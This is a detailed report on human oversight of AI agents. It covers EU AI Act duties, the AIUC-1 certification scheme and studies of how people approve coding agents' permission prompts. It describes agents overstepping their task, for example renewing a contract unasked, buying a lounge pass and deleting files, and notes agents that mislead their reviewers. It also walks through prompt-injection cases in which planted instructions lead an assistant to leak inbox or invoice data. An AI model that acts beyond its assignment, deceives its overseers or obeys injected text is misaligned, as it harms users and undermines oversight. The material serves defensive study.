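Article 14 adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces). The deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. That is a large exception, since a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Other high-risk systems have no equivalent rule, so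 one recruiter may oversee the recruitment agent.

### Automation bias as a legal concept

The EU's legislators included automation bias, a term from psychology, in a legal duty under Article 14. They emphasized this bias in systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision. An approval gate creates this situation because the agent recommends an action and a person decides.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, but the provider doesn't have to show that they overcome it. A provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough. A stricter regulator could answer that oversight must also be effective, and that a warning has no effect if overseers forget it within a month. Article 14 gives no figure to settle this, such as the share of errors an overseer should catch.

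*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess human oversight. A laboratory can measure whether a machine overheats without knowing who will operate it, but an overseer's attention depends partly on the deployer's staffing and workload, which the provider doesn't control. IMDA's indicators could help, even though Singapore's framework has no legal force in Europe. A deployer that can show its recruiters' override rates, response times and results on planted errors has much better evidence of effective oversight than one with a signed training form. Later evidence on how people approve agents' actions adds to the case for requesting these figures.

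### The deployer's duties

Much of the practical work falls on the deployer under Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains these main duties:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data the deployer controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider and authorities if it may present a risk
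- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them
- tell workers before using the system at their workplace, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them

"Authority" is the most demanding requirement in the list. A junior recruiter who can click "reject" but must explain every rejection to an impatient manager has little authority. An assessor could check for authority by asking whether anyone has overruled the agent and what happened next.

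The rule on logs also leaves a gap, because it covers only records that the system generates automatically. If recruiters approve shortlists by email, the agent's log may include the invitations it sent but not the recruiters' approval. A deployer that wants proof of oversight should also record the approvals in the system or keep the emails.

An article published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that deployers often wrongly treat these duties as "the vendor's job". The article predates the EU's decision to postpone the deadlines, but its advice still holds. An organisation needs evidence of how it uses, monitors and logs each system, and how it passes problems to someone who can act. Banks that follow the internal governance rules in EU financial services law are treated as meeting the AI Act's general monitoring duty.

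### The unfinished technical standard

Articles 14 and 26 leave many details open, and the EU relies on technical standards to fill them in. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has officially cited, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing the human oversight standard, prEN 18229-3.

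Part 1 of the series originally covered oversight alongside logging and transparency, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), a listing by Serbia's standards institute. By March 2026 the institute had registered Part 3, on oversight, as a separate project, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026). Germany's standards body published the draft on August 7 and took comments until October 7, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN says the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so a deployer may find less in it about organising its own staff.

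The remaining steps could be quick. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards. If the public enquiry goes well, the two organisations skip the final formal vote and save the comments for the next version. If they use this procedure for Part 3, a requirement that commenters show doesn't work for agents may not be fixed until the second edition.

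European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the European Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, November 27, 2026). Transparency is especially important for the oversight standard because the people who write it will help decide what "effective" means in practice.

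A separate international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, gives guidance on human oversight. Its public enquiry ran until February 16, 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). A company could use the draft for planning, but following it wouldn't by itself create a presumption of compliance with EU law. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

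### One overseer and thousands of steps

Critics object that these duties assume agents work more slowly than they do. If an agent takes 3,000 steps in a day and a person spends ten seconds on each, the review takes more than eight hours and leaves little time to think about any step. IMDA concedes that continuous oversight of every agent workflow becomes "impractical at scale", which is hard to reconcile with the DTA's promise of continuous supervision.

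*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a more specific criticism of Article 14. The abilities it lists presuppose that an overseer can understand the agent's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions, and both may be impossible. An overseer who sees the recruitment agent open 400 CVs in a minute can't tell whether it is judging them fairly, and stopping the agent doesn't recall an email it has already sent.

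*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) draws on a legal analysis by Fink to warn that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures that nobody in that position could realistically have prevented. A provider might then be tempted to spend less on other safeguards because it can always blame the overseer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It does not require a person to approve or even watch every step. The provider of a recruitment agent could let it read and sort CVs freely, but hold every rejection until a recruiter has reviewed it. Australia's addendum is similarly flexible, since it accepts a human on the loop and describes its controls as proportionate to how an agency uses agents.

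This answers the objection about the number of steps. It also partly answers the objection about reversal, because Article 14 lists disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as alternatives. A recruiter who refuses a rejection before the agent sends it has nothing to reverse. But proportionality can increase the burden, because an agent with more autonomy needs stronger oversight. It also doesn't make the agent's behaviour easier to understand. If the agent ranks applicants unfairly at an early step, the recruiter may see only the finished shortlist and approve it.

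To make proportionate oversight workable, *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests that when an agent must wait for approval, the software should hold only the steps that depend on the answer. If a payment agent is waiting for permission to pay one supplier, it can still process another supplier's invoice, but it must not send the first supplier a payment confirmation. Once a manager decides, the software checks the dependent steps against current information before running them. Approvals would then no longer stop all the work, which removes one reason to cut back on them. However, the software would need to look beyond shared data when identifying dependencies, because two invoices that share no data may still draw on the same bank balance.

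*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that purely reactive oversight has limits with agents, and that people should do more of the oversight before the agent acts. It maps this approach to the abilities in Article 14 and finds the two compatible. For the recruitment agent, a recruiter and an engineer could decide in advance which criteria the agent may use and which results should make it stop. Deployers assign the overseers, but if reactive oversight alone isn't effective, providers also have a duty to make effective oversight possible. A provider that sells a recruitment agent with only a live activity feed and a stop button would then struggle to show that it complies.

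## AIUC-1: certifying agents by audit and testing

AIUC-1 is a private, voluntary certification standard for AI agents. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also sells insurance for agents. To get a certificate, a vendor lets an auditor examine its policies, settings and logs, and lets AIUC run adversarial tests on the agent.

AIUC is a Californian start-up that Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani founded in 2024. It launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 and, according to Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, raised $15 million that July at a valuation of about $57 million. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, researchers from MIT, Stanford and the research non-profit MITRE co-developed the standard. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate.

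### Six domains and 51 requirements

In July 2026 AIUC responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. Its response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reproduces the July 15 release of the standard. That release has 53 numbered requirements, but AIUC has merged two into others, leaving 51.

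| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can access |
| B. Security | 10 | Prevent unauthorised agent actions |
| C. Safety | 12 | Flag high-risk outputs for human review |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Log the system's activity |
| F. Society | 2 | Prevent catastrophic misuse |

Each requirement contains one or more controls. Limebear counts 130 controls, half of them mandatory and half optional. Some requirements are entirely optional, and others include supplemental controls that a company can skip. AIUC uses "should" for core controls and "may" for supplemental ones, whereas "should" is the weaker term in Australia's addendum. The requirements also depend on what the agent does, and some apply to voice agents but not to text agents.

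AIUC updates the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, and LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 items for that version. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate*, from March 2026, gives a total of 51, the same as the July release, apparently because it still counts the two merged requirements. A buyer should ask for the date of the release behind a certificate, because the number of requirements doesn't identify the release.

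### Additions for coding agents

A008 and B010 are probably the two requirements that raised the total from 49 to 51, and both suit coding agents. Under A008, the company should detect passwords, keys and other secrets when a user pastes them into a prompt, keep them out of generated code and store them securely. One suggested method is to fetch a key only when a tool needs it, so that it never enters the model's input.

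B010 covers the security of the code an agent writes. The agent should use established patterns for database queries and login systems, and should avoid risky dependencies (packages of other people's code). Suggested measures include checking that a package exists before adding it. Models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under an invented name.

The July text of B006, the requirement on unauthorised actions, also contains supplemental controls that fit coding agents. They include sandboxes for code the agent runs, scans of its configuration files for injected instructions, and a hook that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. None of these requires the agent to ask a person before it runs a command or deletes a file.

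### The items on guardrails and oversight

Four requirements deal most directly with limits on actions and with human control: B006, C007, C009 and D003. AIUC labels C007 and C009 optional but not the other two, so B006 and D003 appear to be mandatory for agents that can take actions.

| Requirement | Status | Core evidence | Supplemental |
|---|---|---|---|
| B006, unauthorised actions | Apparently mandatory | Restrictions on the services an agent can reach; monitoring and alerts | Sandboxes, policy checks before tool calls |
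| C007, high-risk outputs | Optional | Criteria for high-risk outputs; settings of the detection software | Procedure for human review |
| C009, intervention | Optional | Ways for users to pause, stop or redirect the system and report problems | Regular review of feedback and interventions |
| D003, unsafe tool calls | Apparently mandatory | Validation settings; rate limits and transaction caps; tool-call records | Human approval of sensitive operations |

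B006 limits which systems an agent can access, and D003 limits what it can do in them. Under B006, the payment agent could access the invoices mailbox, the supplier records and the bank, and an alert would go off if it tried to open the payroll system. Under D003, software would check the values in each payment request, cap the amounts and log every call.

AIUC gives the FSB an example of a similar agent that might attempt an unauthorised refund or call the wrong payment tool. The company supplies its settings, limits and call records as evidence. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The report lists the pass criterion, the findings, any fixes and the retest results. This is much better evidence than a yes on a questionnaire because it shows both that the limit exists and how it held up under attack.

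AIUC-1 treats human approval of sensitive tool calls (D003.4) as supplemental. The payment agent could therefore earn a certificate without the approval gate that OWASP's verification standard requires, as long as the company validates, caps and logs the agent's payments.

AIUC told the FSB that actions with material consequences need controls suited to the risk, which may include human approval, limits on value or automated monitoring. This flexibility makes sense for an agent that issues thousands of $10 refunds, where a cap probably protects the company better than a tired reviewer would. It makes less sense for invoices, because a cap doesn't detect fraud.

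C007 requires less human review than its title suggests. A company that chooses this optional requirement must define high-risk outputs and set up software to detect them. Because the review procedure is supplemental, the company could meet the core of C007 without assigning anyone to read the flagged outputs. An alert also doesn't necessarily hold an output back, so a harmful email may reach a supplier before a reviewer sees it.

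myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, which reproduces an earlier version of C007, describes the typical evidence. For the criteria, it is a policy document. For detection, a screenshot of code or a configuration file is enough, and for the supplemental procedure the company might show a review queue with target response times. A screenshot establishes that a detection rule exists, but an auditor would need test cases to find out how many dangerous outputs the rule misses.

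C009 is an optional requirement for controls that let users pause, stop or redirect the system. These controls must be accessible to people with disabilities, for example through a screen reader. The standard's failure plans mention the ability to freeze a system only as an example, so a buyer who wants a tested kill switch should ask about it separately.

The scheme is also lenient about records of approval. AIUC advised the FSB that oversight should rely on verifiable records of what an agent did, including human approvals and overrides, rather than on the model's account of its reasoning. But in AIUC-1, logging approvals and making logs tamper-evident are both supplemental. A certified company might therefore have an approval gate and still be unable to prove who approved a payment.

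### From scoping to renewal

Sigman (2026) writes in *What is AIUC-1* that certification usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited. The vendor first chooses which agent to certify. Sigman says vendors with several agents typically start with the riskiest, such as those with the most autonomy or the most sensitive data.

AIUC's staff then compare the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, and help fill the gaps. For the payment agent, they might find no limit on how much it can pay in a day. The vendor would add a limit and document it before testing began.

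Next, AIUC tests the agent in production, the live system that customers use. It attempts prompt injection and unsafe tool calls, and checks for data leaks, invented facts and harmful outputs. An auditor then assesses the evidence against the requirements. Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs.

Accounts differ on who decides whether to issue the certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor does. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. AIUC describes the same process and says it reviews the assessment materials before issuing the certificate, so AIUC makes the final decision.

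Auditors also include Coalfire, BDO and Grant Thornton. The British standards company BSI performs one part of the certification, the Operational Controls Audit, which covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC accredits the auditors itself. Sensiba received provisional accreditation while its witness audit, in which an accreditor observes the auditor at work, was still under way.

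The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and an auditor reviews the legal, operational and technical controls again each year.

### Certified products and their test results

ElevenLabs was the first voice AI company to earn the certificate. Limebear reports that ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories and that this demonstrated their "robustness", but doesn't say how many tests they failed. The number of tests shows how much effort went into the evaluation, but to judge the agents, a buyer needs to know how many tests they failed in each category and how serious the failures were.

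Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. If a system passes *n* independent, representative tests without a failure, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is roughly:

**3 / n**

For 5,835 tests, the limit is about 0.05%. If ElevenLabs' tests were spread evenly over the 14 categories, each category would have about 417 tests and a limit of about 0.7%, or seven mishandled attacks in every 1,000. The true figure could be higher, because attackers keep changing an attack until it works rather than picking attacks at random.

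Companies that build agents on ElevenLabs' platform can rely on some of its controls, and Limebear says they start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, took four weeks to certify a voice agent that answers enquiries, and its engineers spent less than two hours configuring the tests. But the requirements the platform doesn't already meet matter most for an agent with unusual powers. If the company behind the payment agent bought a certified platform and connected it to its bank, the platform's earlier tests wouldn't have covered that connection.

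Recraft (2025) announced that it was the first AI image-generation company to earn the certificate, which is surprising for an agent standard. In its response to the FSB, AIUC proposes defining an AI agent as software that can select, sequence and execute actions in pursuit of a goal. An image generator that only returned a picture would not meet this definition, so a buyer can't infer from the certificate alone that a product was tested on payments, deletions or other consequential actions.

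### ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Controls Matrix

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers an organisation's AI management system (its policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing risk), not any particular agent. Sensiba draws the same distinction, though it sells audits against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 and benefits when clients seek both certificates.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
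| What the auditor assesses | A particular agent and its controls | The organisation's management of AI |
| Attacks on the agent | Before certification, then quarterly | Not part of the certification |
| Audit cycle | Annual | Three years, with annual surveillance audits |
| Who accredits the auditors | AIUC | Separate accreditation bodies |

ISO/IEC 42001 does better in the last row. BSI, for instance, holds accreditation for that standard from three bodies, in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. These bodies, which didn't write the standard, check whether an auditor is competent to issue certificates. AIUC-1 has no comparable outside check on its auditors.

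The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance takes a third approach with its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for AI systems. In *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, Bregkou (2026) describes the July update as significant. The matrix comes with separate auditing guidelines for companies that develop models, build applications or buy AI.

The division by role helps establish who is responsible for what. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to confirm that a provider has specific policies for checking its models and tracks their versions. The alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells them to ask whether contracts with AI vendors make liability clear. If the payment agent sent money to a fraudster, those contract terms could determine who bears the loss. AIUC-1 also has an optional control for dividing security duties between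 a platform and the company that deploys it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* calls for auditors to use professional judgement and adapt their procedures to current practice, rather than prescribing a fixed test for every control. An expert could therefore design a thorough test for the payment agent, while a less careful auditor might accept a policy document.

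The Cloud Security Alliance has also mapped the matrix to AIUC-1, in its *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping*, to help organisations with an AIUC-1 certificate meet the matrix's requirements. The mapping uses version 1.0 of the matrix, and its review period ended in December 2025. The matrix and AIUC-1 have both changed since then, so a company can't assume that a match in the mapping still holds.

### An insurer that writes, tests and certifies

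AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* calls this chain of incentives the most consequential issue with the scheme, and cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC also helps fill gaps, which adds a further conflict because its testers may be judging safeguards that their colleagues recommended.

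Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate their debt. This contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. The rating agencies, by contrast, didn't insure the debt they rated.

The strength of that incentive depends on the sums involved. Suppose AIUC earned $60,000 a year from certifying and insuring an agent, and an overlooked weakness added a 3% chance of a $1 million claim. Even if AIUC paid the whole claim, the expected cost would be $30,000, so certifying the agent would still be profitable. The incentive would be weaker if another insurer shared the loss and disappear if the vendor took the certificate without the insurance. The risk of damage to AIUC's reputation could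 also discourage carelessness, but mainly if the public learned which certified agents had failed.

In its response to the FSB, AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest. It recommends that financial institutions remain free to choose any suitable framework or method, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". The disclosure is welcome, but it doesn't separate AIUC's roles. A stronger safeguard would be for an organisation with no stake in AIUC to accredit the auditors and repeat a sample of the tests.

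The vendor's choice of scope and auditor can also weaken the certification. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify, including which tools and data flows are in scope. The vendor also picks its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and a firm known for failing clients may lose work to a more lenient one. AIUC's own testing reduces this risk for the agent's behaviour, but the choice of auditor still affects how closely anyone examines the vendor's policies and records.

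### Certifying a system that keeps changing

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts a year, during which a vendor can quickly replace the agent's model. AIUC addresses this mainly by testing every quarter, more often than the annual reviews of ISO/IEC 42001. A weakness that appears the day after a test could still go unnoticed for three months.

The standard also covers changes between tests. Under requirement E004, the vendor must define which changes need approval and name a person to approve each kind. C002 requires the vendor to test those changes before deployment. If the vendor replaced the payment agent's model, it would have to test the new version and record who approved it.

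However, E004's examples include a new model, major changes to the system prompt and the removal of a guardrail, but not a new tool or a higher approval threshold. AIUC included both in the longer list of reasons to reassess a system that it proposed to the FSB. Either change could make the payment agent far more dangerous without affecting its ordinary test scores, so AIUC should add both to its own standard.

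### What a certificate is worth to buyers, insurers and courts

The certificate gives buyers useful evidence that someone has tested agent-specific controls. Zeltser advises them to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. The safety and society domains also deserve close attention, because documents alone can satisfy some of their requirements. For the two society requirements, the core evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model, so the agent's vendor may not have tested anything itself.

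AIUC says a vendor's certificate doesn't show that the buyer has set up a particular use properly in its own systems, and doesn't transfer accountability. A company that bought a certified payment agent and gave it unrestricted access to its bank would still be responsible for that decision.

Insurers can make the certificate a condition of cover. Limebear says it made insurance available for the agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. This shows that an insurer is willing to price the risk, but not that certified agents cause fewer losses. Showing that would require claims data on certified and uncertified agents doing similar work, and neither Limebear nor AIUC's response to the FSB provides any.

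In court, a certificate could help a company argue that it took reasonable care. US courts generally treat compliance with an industry standard as relevant evidence but not a complete defence to negligence. The other side could reply that AIUC-1 left human approval optional and that OWASP's verification standard already listed it as a basic requirement for financial transfers.

Some laws explicitly count following a framework in a company's favor. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, protects a company that discovers a violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's risk profile for generative AI or another recognised AI risk management framework. The Act doesn't name AIUC-1, so a company would have to argue that the standard qualifies. AIUC's quarterly tests might help more directly, because the Act also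 protects companies that discover violations through adversarial testing. But the protection covers only violations of the Act, which the state's attorney general enforces, so it wouldn't protect the payment agent's owner from a supplier's lawsuit over a missing payment.

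## Permission prompts in coding agents: how people approve in practice

AIUC-1 allows companies to leave out human approval. How much protection they lose by doing so depends on how often reviewers stop bad requests. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which can ask a developer for permission dozens of times a day.

### When developers call for a person

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31, is a simple test for deciding when an agent needs supervision. It lists three properties:

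- the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- the agent can access sensitive systems or private data
- the agent can change something or communicate externally

Until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these three things in one session: read untrusted input, access private data, and send data out on its own. If it can do all three, an injected instruction can make it leak private data. In Meta's example, a spam email tells an email assistant to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three abilities stops the attack, so the assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to the real inbox, or send a message only after a person has checked the draft.

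Some tasks need all three properties in the same session. Meta says an agent doing such a task should not operate autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The payment agent clearly needs all three, because it reads invoices from strangers, looks up suppliers' bank details, and sends money and email.

The rule covers only the worst consequences of prompt injection, so it would not stop the payment agent from misplacing a decimal point in a genuine invoice. It also depends heavily on the approver, because Meta accepts human confirmation as a control on the third property. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant may search the web and use private data, as long as the user confirms every booking and payment and the assistant opens only web addresses returned by trusted sources. Meta concedes that this design can still fail if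 the user confirms without checking.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for security chiefs, asks how serious an outcome an agent can complete before someone or something else has to decide. In one example, which is close to the payment agent, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, and a payment cap would let the renewal through, even though it commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

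OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for new commitments, while letting routine invoices go ahead. In its checklist, OpenAI also asks for "an independent check" before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. The guide is looser than OWASP's verification standard because software could perform that check, but it is stricter about what the request shows reviewers. They should see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

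### Claude Code's prompts and usage figures

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's computer, where it can edit files and run shell commands. By default, it originally read files freely but asked before changing a file or running most commands. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* warned that constantly clicking to approve actions leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

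Anthropic has since released usage figures in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the table, a "turn" lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Report | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions when new, and in over 40% by their 750th session | Users who signed up after September 19, 2025 |
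| February 2026 | Users interrupt 5% of turns at around 10 sessions, and about 9% once experienced | The same users |
| March 2026 | Users accept 93% of permission prompts | Usage data, no sample size |
| August 2026 | Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans | Usage data, no sample size |
| August 2026 | 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed | Usage data, no sample size |

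Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In oversight terms, users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits".

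The data are better evidence for the change in behaviour than for the claim about safety. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons specifically concerned a dangerous action. Developers can also undo most mistakes in code, which isn't true of bank transfers. Anthropic says the pattern may not carry over to fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

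### Reading a 97% approval rate

Approval rates, like the rejection rates that IMDA suggests tracking, reveal little about how carefully people review requests unless someone knows how many requests were bad. Anthropic suggests that a 97% approval rate in Claude Code means many users are clicking reflexively. They may be, but if 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

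Most requests are probably harmless. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. This figure is only a rough guide to what Claude Code users see, because the calls came from many kinds of agents and a model classified them.

The comparison with plans is hard to interpret too. Users may reject 39% of plans because they read plans more carefully than single commands. But a plan also gives users more to disagree with, such as the choice of database, and rejecting a plan for that reason has nothing to do with safety.

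The approval rate also excludes actions that never triggered a prompt. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these users had rules so broad that they allowed practically any code to run. If a rule allows all Python programs, for example, the agent can use one to delete files without triggering a prompt.

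*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. These reports are evidence of how approval fails but not of how often, because people rarely file a report when an agent behaves well.

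### Planting dangerous requests

Researchers can measure how often people approve requests they should reject by planting bad ones. In Anthropic's test, the largest of this kind, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, and approving the command had no real effect.

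Anthropic reports that 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but unless the software placed the command at random, the people who reached 50 prompts may have approved prompts faster from the start. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it used the test to justify replacing prompts with its own classifier. Even so, 13.6% is so low that accounting for these problems would not raise it to a level any company would call effective oversight.

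*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better permission prompts help with requests that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

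The experiment had 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 assigned to each of four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
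| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The volunteers approved far fewer unsafe requests when the screen gave them more facts. The evidence that also stating the consequence helps is weaker. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower when the screen also stated the consequence, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two screens.

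Everyday tasks produce similar failures. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each participant either reviewed every action, reviewed only the actions that a model referred to them, or set an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule in advance for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

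| | Approve every action | Model filters requests | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-task actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Participants felt highly in control under all three systems, including the one that blocked the least. However, out-of-task actions aren't necessarily harmful. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have welcomed the call.

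The three experiments had very different results for ordinary approval. People stopped 13.6% of bad requests in Anthropic's test, 45% in Hossain and colleagues' test with the simplest screen, and nearly 60% in Yan's. The people and tasks differed, and so did the frequency of bad requests. Anthropic's test had one in a whole session, while bad requests made up half of the total in Hossain and colleagues' test and 7 of 18 in Yan's. People who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. Real attacks and serious errors are rare, so Anthropic's test is the closest to ordinary work in this respect. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare.

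People who review an agent's work carefully can still miss defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. So when a manager says they reviewed a payment carefully, that is poor evidence that they would have noticed a mistake.

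People do badly when an agent actively misleads them, a risk OWASP lists as ASI09. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested 303 participants and found that many were susceptible to such deception. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user's work and checks that take little effort.

### Fewer and better-chosen prompts

Kaptein and colleagues argue that the important decisions are when to ask, what to show and what an approval permits afterwards, all of which come before the prompt appears. Developers also seem to want these decisions made in advance. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who work with coding agents, proposes that agents take low-risk actions without asking, get approval for risky ones, and never take some actions.

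Showing people fewer permission prompts doesn't by itself make them better at refusing. In Yan's experiment, the model removed eight prompts, all for actions the task required, but participants blocked no more of the seven out-of-task actions than people who saw every request. However, 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. In Anthropic's test, the refusal rate was lowest after 50 prompts, so a filter may help more over a full working day. But people never see a harmful request that the filter mistakes for a safe one.

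Letting users write the rules has a different weakness. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent made a request. They then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because the first figure leaves out actions that a rule had already allowed or blocked. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment, although the group still blocked less without them.

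Answering "never" would have worked better for private information, since every request for it in the simulated day went beyond the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose that answer. For the payment agent, the company could set such rules centrally, for example by banning payments to any account that a supplier changed within the last week.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against learning rules from past clicks, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a manager has approved 40 payments in a row without reading them, a system that treats this as a preference for automatic approval would approve later payments without any human review.

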